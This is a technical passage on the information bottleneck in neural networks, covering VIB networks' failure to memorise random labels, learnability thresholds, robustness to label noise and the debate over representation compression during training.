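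In a smaller experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues tested what happens when the information in the representation barely varies. They trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, while holding the estimated I(X;Z) near 1.5, about half its unconstrained value. The generalisation gap had a correlation of 0.38 with I(X;Z|Y) alone and 0.41 when the encoder term was added. It had almost no correlation with the number of parameters.

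In a further set of 216 networks, adding a bottleneck penalty made the information in the representation a worse predictor of the generalisation gap. A quantity that predicts generalisation in ordinary networks may therefore predict it less well when networks are trained to reduce that quantity.

### Why bottleneck networks did not learn random labels

Ordinary networks memorised random labels on Fashion-MNIST, but Fischer's VIB and CEB networks failed to learn them when ρ was below 6. Yet at ρ = 6, equivalent to β of about 0.0025, the penalty for storing a label adds only about 0.006 to the loss, while storing it lowers the cross-entropy by 2.30. The penalty would have to be about 400 times as strong to cancel that reduction.

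The narrow, four-dimensional representation is unlikely to be the cause, because Fischer's ordinary networks also passed their images through a four-dimensional layer and still memorised the labels. Four dimensions can easily hold ten well-separated codes. The bottleneck networks also added noise, which could slow learning, but training could reduce it. Fischer tested ρ up to 7, and a threshold of 6 implies that the networks above it, which had the weakest penalties, did learn.

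A more likely cause is that the penalty outweighs the benefit of the first steps towards memorisation. Before an encoder can reach a code that identifies every label, it has to pass through irregular codes that contain much more information about the images than about their labels. Suppose an early code carries 5 nats about the image and 0.01 nats about the label. At β = 0.0025, the penalty adds 0.0125 to the loss, while the cross-entropy can fall by at most 0.01. Training would then push the network back towards a code that contains no information about the image.

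Wu and colleagues analysed when a bottleneck network can leave this trivial solution. They call a dataset learnable at a given β if some representation has a better objective than one that ignores the image. They proved that the trivial representation is always a stationary point, where a very small change has no first-order effect on the objective. A small change can improve the objective when

β < c²,

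where c is the strongest correlation between any function of the image and any function of the label. (Wu and colleagues multiply the label term instead, so their values of β are inverted here.)

If there are two equally common, clearly separated classes and a share r of the labels is flipped, c² is (1 − 2r)². Wu and colleagues tested this on artificial data by training VIB networks at many penalty strengths:

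| Flipped labels | Predicted largest β for learning | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 48% | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

When nearly half the labels are flipped, even a penalty of 0.002 prevents learning. The formula treats the flips as unpredictable. A network can in principle predict fixed random labels by memorising them, but early in training it has not yet learned to tell individual images apart.

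A rough calculation suggests why a penalty near 0.0025 could be enough in Fischer's experiment. Suppose that early in training the encoder can only form weighted sums of k features. With n random labels, the best sum will by chance have a squared correlation of about k/n with a given label, such as "trouser". Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 50 features give about 0.0008 and 150 give about 0.0025. With true labels, a single feature that detects trousers could have a squared correlation hundreds of times as large. The estimate is crude because the network's features change during training and its starting code is not exactly trivial.

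Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment gives direct evidence that the starting point matters. They trained 73 VIB networks, each with a wide residual network as its encoder and a ten-dimensional code with fixed noise. On average, 20% of the labels were wrong, mostly through confusion between similar classes; 28% of cats, for example, were labelled "dog". The wrong labels were redrawn during training, so the networks could not memorise them.

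The theory predicted that learning was possible up to β = 0.954. This limit is close to 1 despite the noise because it depends on the most predictable part of the data, and the noise rarely confused vehicles with animals. But networks trained from scratch learned only when β was below 0.4. Wu and colleagues therefore started every network at β = 0.01 and strengthened the penalty over 10,000 training steps. The networks then kept what they had learned at values up to the predicted limit, and remained stable for most of another 200,000 steps.

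Between β = 0.4 and 0.95, the network could therefore keep a useful representation it had already learned, even though training from scratch with the same loss did not produce one. Fixed noise may have contributed, since Wu and colleagues note that it tends to lower a network's effective capacity. The same schedule could test the explanation for Fischer's result, though Fischer does not report such a run. If a network memorised fixed random labels under a very weak penalty and retained them as β rose towards 1, the failure to memorise them from scratch would be due to difficulty in training.

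The penalty also affects how many classes a network can distinguish. In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer (2020) trained VIB networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise at many values of β. As the penalty weakened, training accuracy rose in jumps, and their theory links each jump to the network learning to distinguish new classes. They conjecture that there are at most nine jumps for ten classes. A stronger bottleneck can therefore remove useful distinctions between classes, whether or not it removes memorised exceptions.

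### Partly wrong labels

Partly wrong labels are a harder test of the bottleneck than fully random ones, because the correct labels help the network leave the trivial solution, and it can then memorise the wrong ones. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that VIB is inherently vulnerable to such noise, because its loss rewards information about wrong labels as much as information about correct ones.

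The LaT-IB paper compares VIB with several alternatives on CIFAR-10. One replaces VIB's cross-entropy with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Another corrects the labels with ProMix before training VIB on them. The paper's own method, LaT-IB, uses two encoders, one meant to capture the clean labels and the other the noise. CIFAR-10N is a version of the dataset with real human labelling mistakes.

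| Training labels | VIB | VIB with robust loss | ProMix, then VIB | LaT-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random noise | 81.5% | 88.4% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| 50% random noise | 72.6% | 84.8% | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| 40% noise between similar classes | 79.3% | 81.3% | 91.9% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 73.8% | 78.9% | 91.2% | 88.0% |

The information penalty alone did not protect VIB from wrong labels. At 50% random label noise, changing only the label loss raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. ProMix and LaT-IB did better still, but both also augment their data by mixing training images, so the way they handle labels may not explain their whole advantage.

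An ordinary ResNet-34 also did better than VIB in preliminary tests. With 50% random noise, it reached 79.4%, while VIB at β = 0.01 reached only 10.0%, no better than guessing. The 72.6% for VIB in the table presumably comes from a different β, which Huang and colleagues do not state. In a second comparison, ResNet-34 reached 77.8% and VIB 73.8%. It is unclear which labels this comparison used, because Huang and colleagues describe them as having 40% noise between similar classes, but the VIB figure matches their result for CIFAR-10N.

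The collapse at β = 0.01 is another case where training failed well below the theoretical limit. If half the labels are redrawn at random from ten classes, 55% of the images in each class keep the correct label and 5% get each of the others. Wu and colleagues' formula then gives a limit of β = 0.25, below which learning should be possible even if the network memorises nothing. The penalty in the failed run was 25 times weaker.

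Huang and colleagues also trained VIB networks on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, with and without the information penalty, and plotted their representations. The penalty made the clusters of images more compact but slightly lowered accuracy.

### Do ordinary networks compress their representations?

Some researchers have argued that ordinary training already compresses representations, and that this explains why networks generalise. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked the information in each layer of a small network during training. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), they described a short fitting phase, in which I(X;Z) rises, then a much longer compression phase, in which it falls. They claimed that the compression phase is why deep networks generalise well, according to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021),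 which casts doubt on whether the link is causal.

The first difficulty is measuring I(X;Z), which can be infinite in a deterministic network. Researchers therefore often sort the activations into bins and measure the information in the bin numbers, which makes the result depend on the activation function. The original network used tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1.

Suppose four images produce the values 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 before tanh. The outputs are 0.29, 0.54, 0.72 and 0.83, which fall into four different bins if each bin is 0.2 wide. The measured information about the image is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If training makes the weights five times as large, the outputs become 0.905, 0.995, 0.9998 and 0.99999. All four fall into the top bin, and the measured information drops to zero, although the exact outputs still identify each image. With ReLU, the larger weights would give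 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, which stay in separate bins.

Saxe and colleagues reported in 2018 that compression depended on the activation function. They found it in tanh networks but not in the ReLU layers of comparable networks, as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. But Saxe and colleagues found that tanh networks also compressed with full-batch training, while ReLU networks did not compress with either stochastic or full-batch training.

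Goldfeld and colleagues, also in 2018, added noise to the activations so that the true information was finite. They linked compression to clustering, in which the representations of images from the same class move closer together until the noise makes them hard to tell apart. Clustering is a real change in the geometry of the representation, but how much information it removes depends on the noise level.

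Later measurements did not settle the question:

- Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the estimates to the range of each layer's activations. They found compression even without functions that flatten out like tanh, but the amount varied greatly between starting weights.
- *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in either the convolutional or the fully connected layers of standard convolutional networks, even with tanh.
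- *Information Bottleneck* (2021) used networks whose activations have limited precision, which makes exact calculation possible. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Larger networks lost no information even at low precision.

The evidence that compression causes generalisation is weaker still. Saxe and colleagues found two networks that generalised very differently, although both showed the same pattern of information and neither compressed. Another network compressed its representation but still had a large generalisation gap.

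Chelombiev and colleagues found that only compression in the last layer was positively correlated with generalisation. They also found that a penalty on the squared weights, as in weight decay, increased compression and prevented overfitting. So compression and good generalisation can occur together because the same regulariser produces both.
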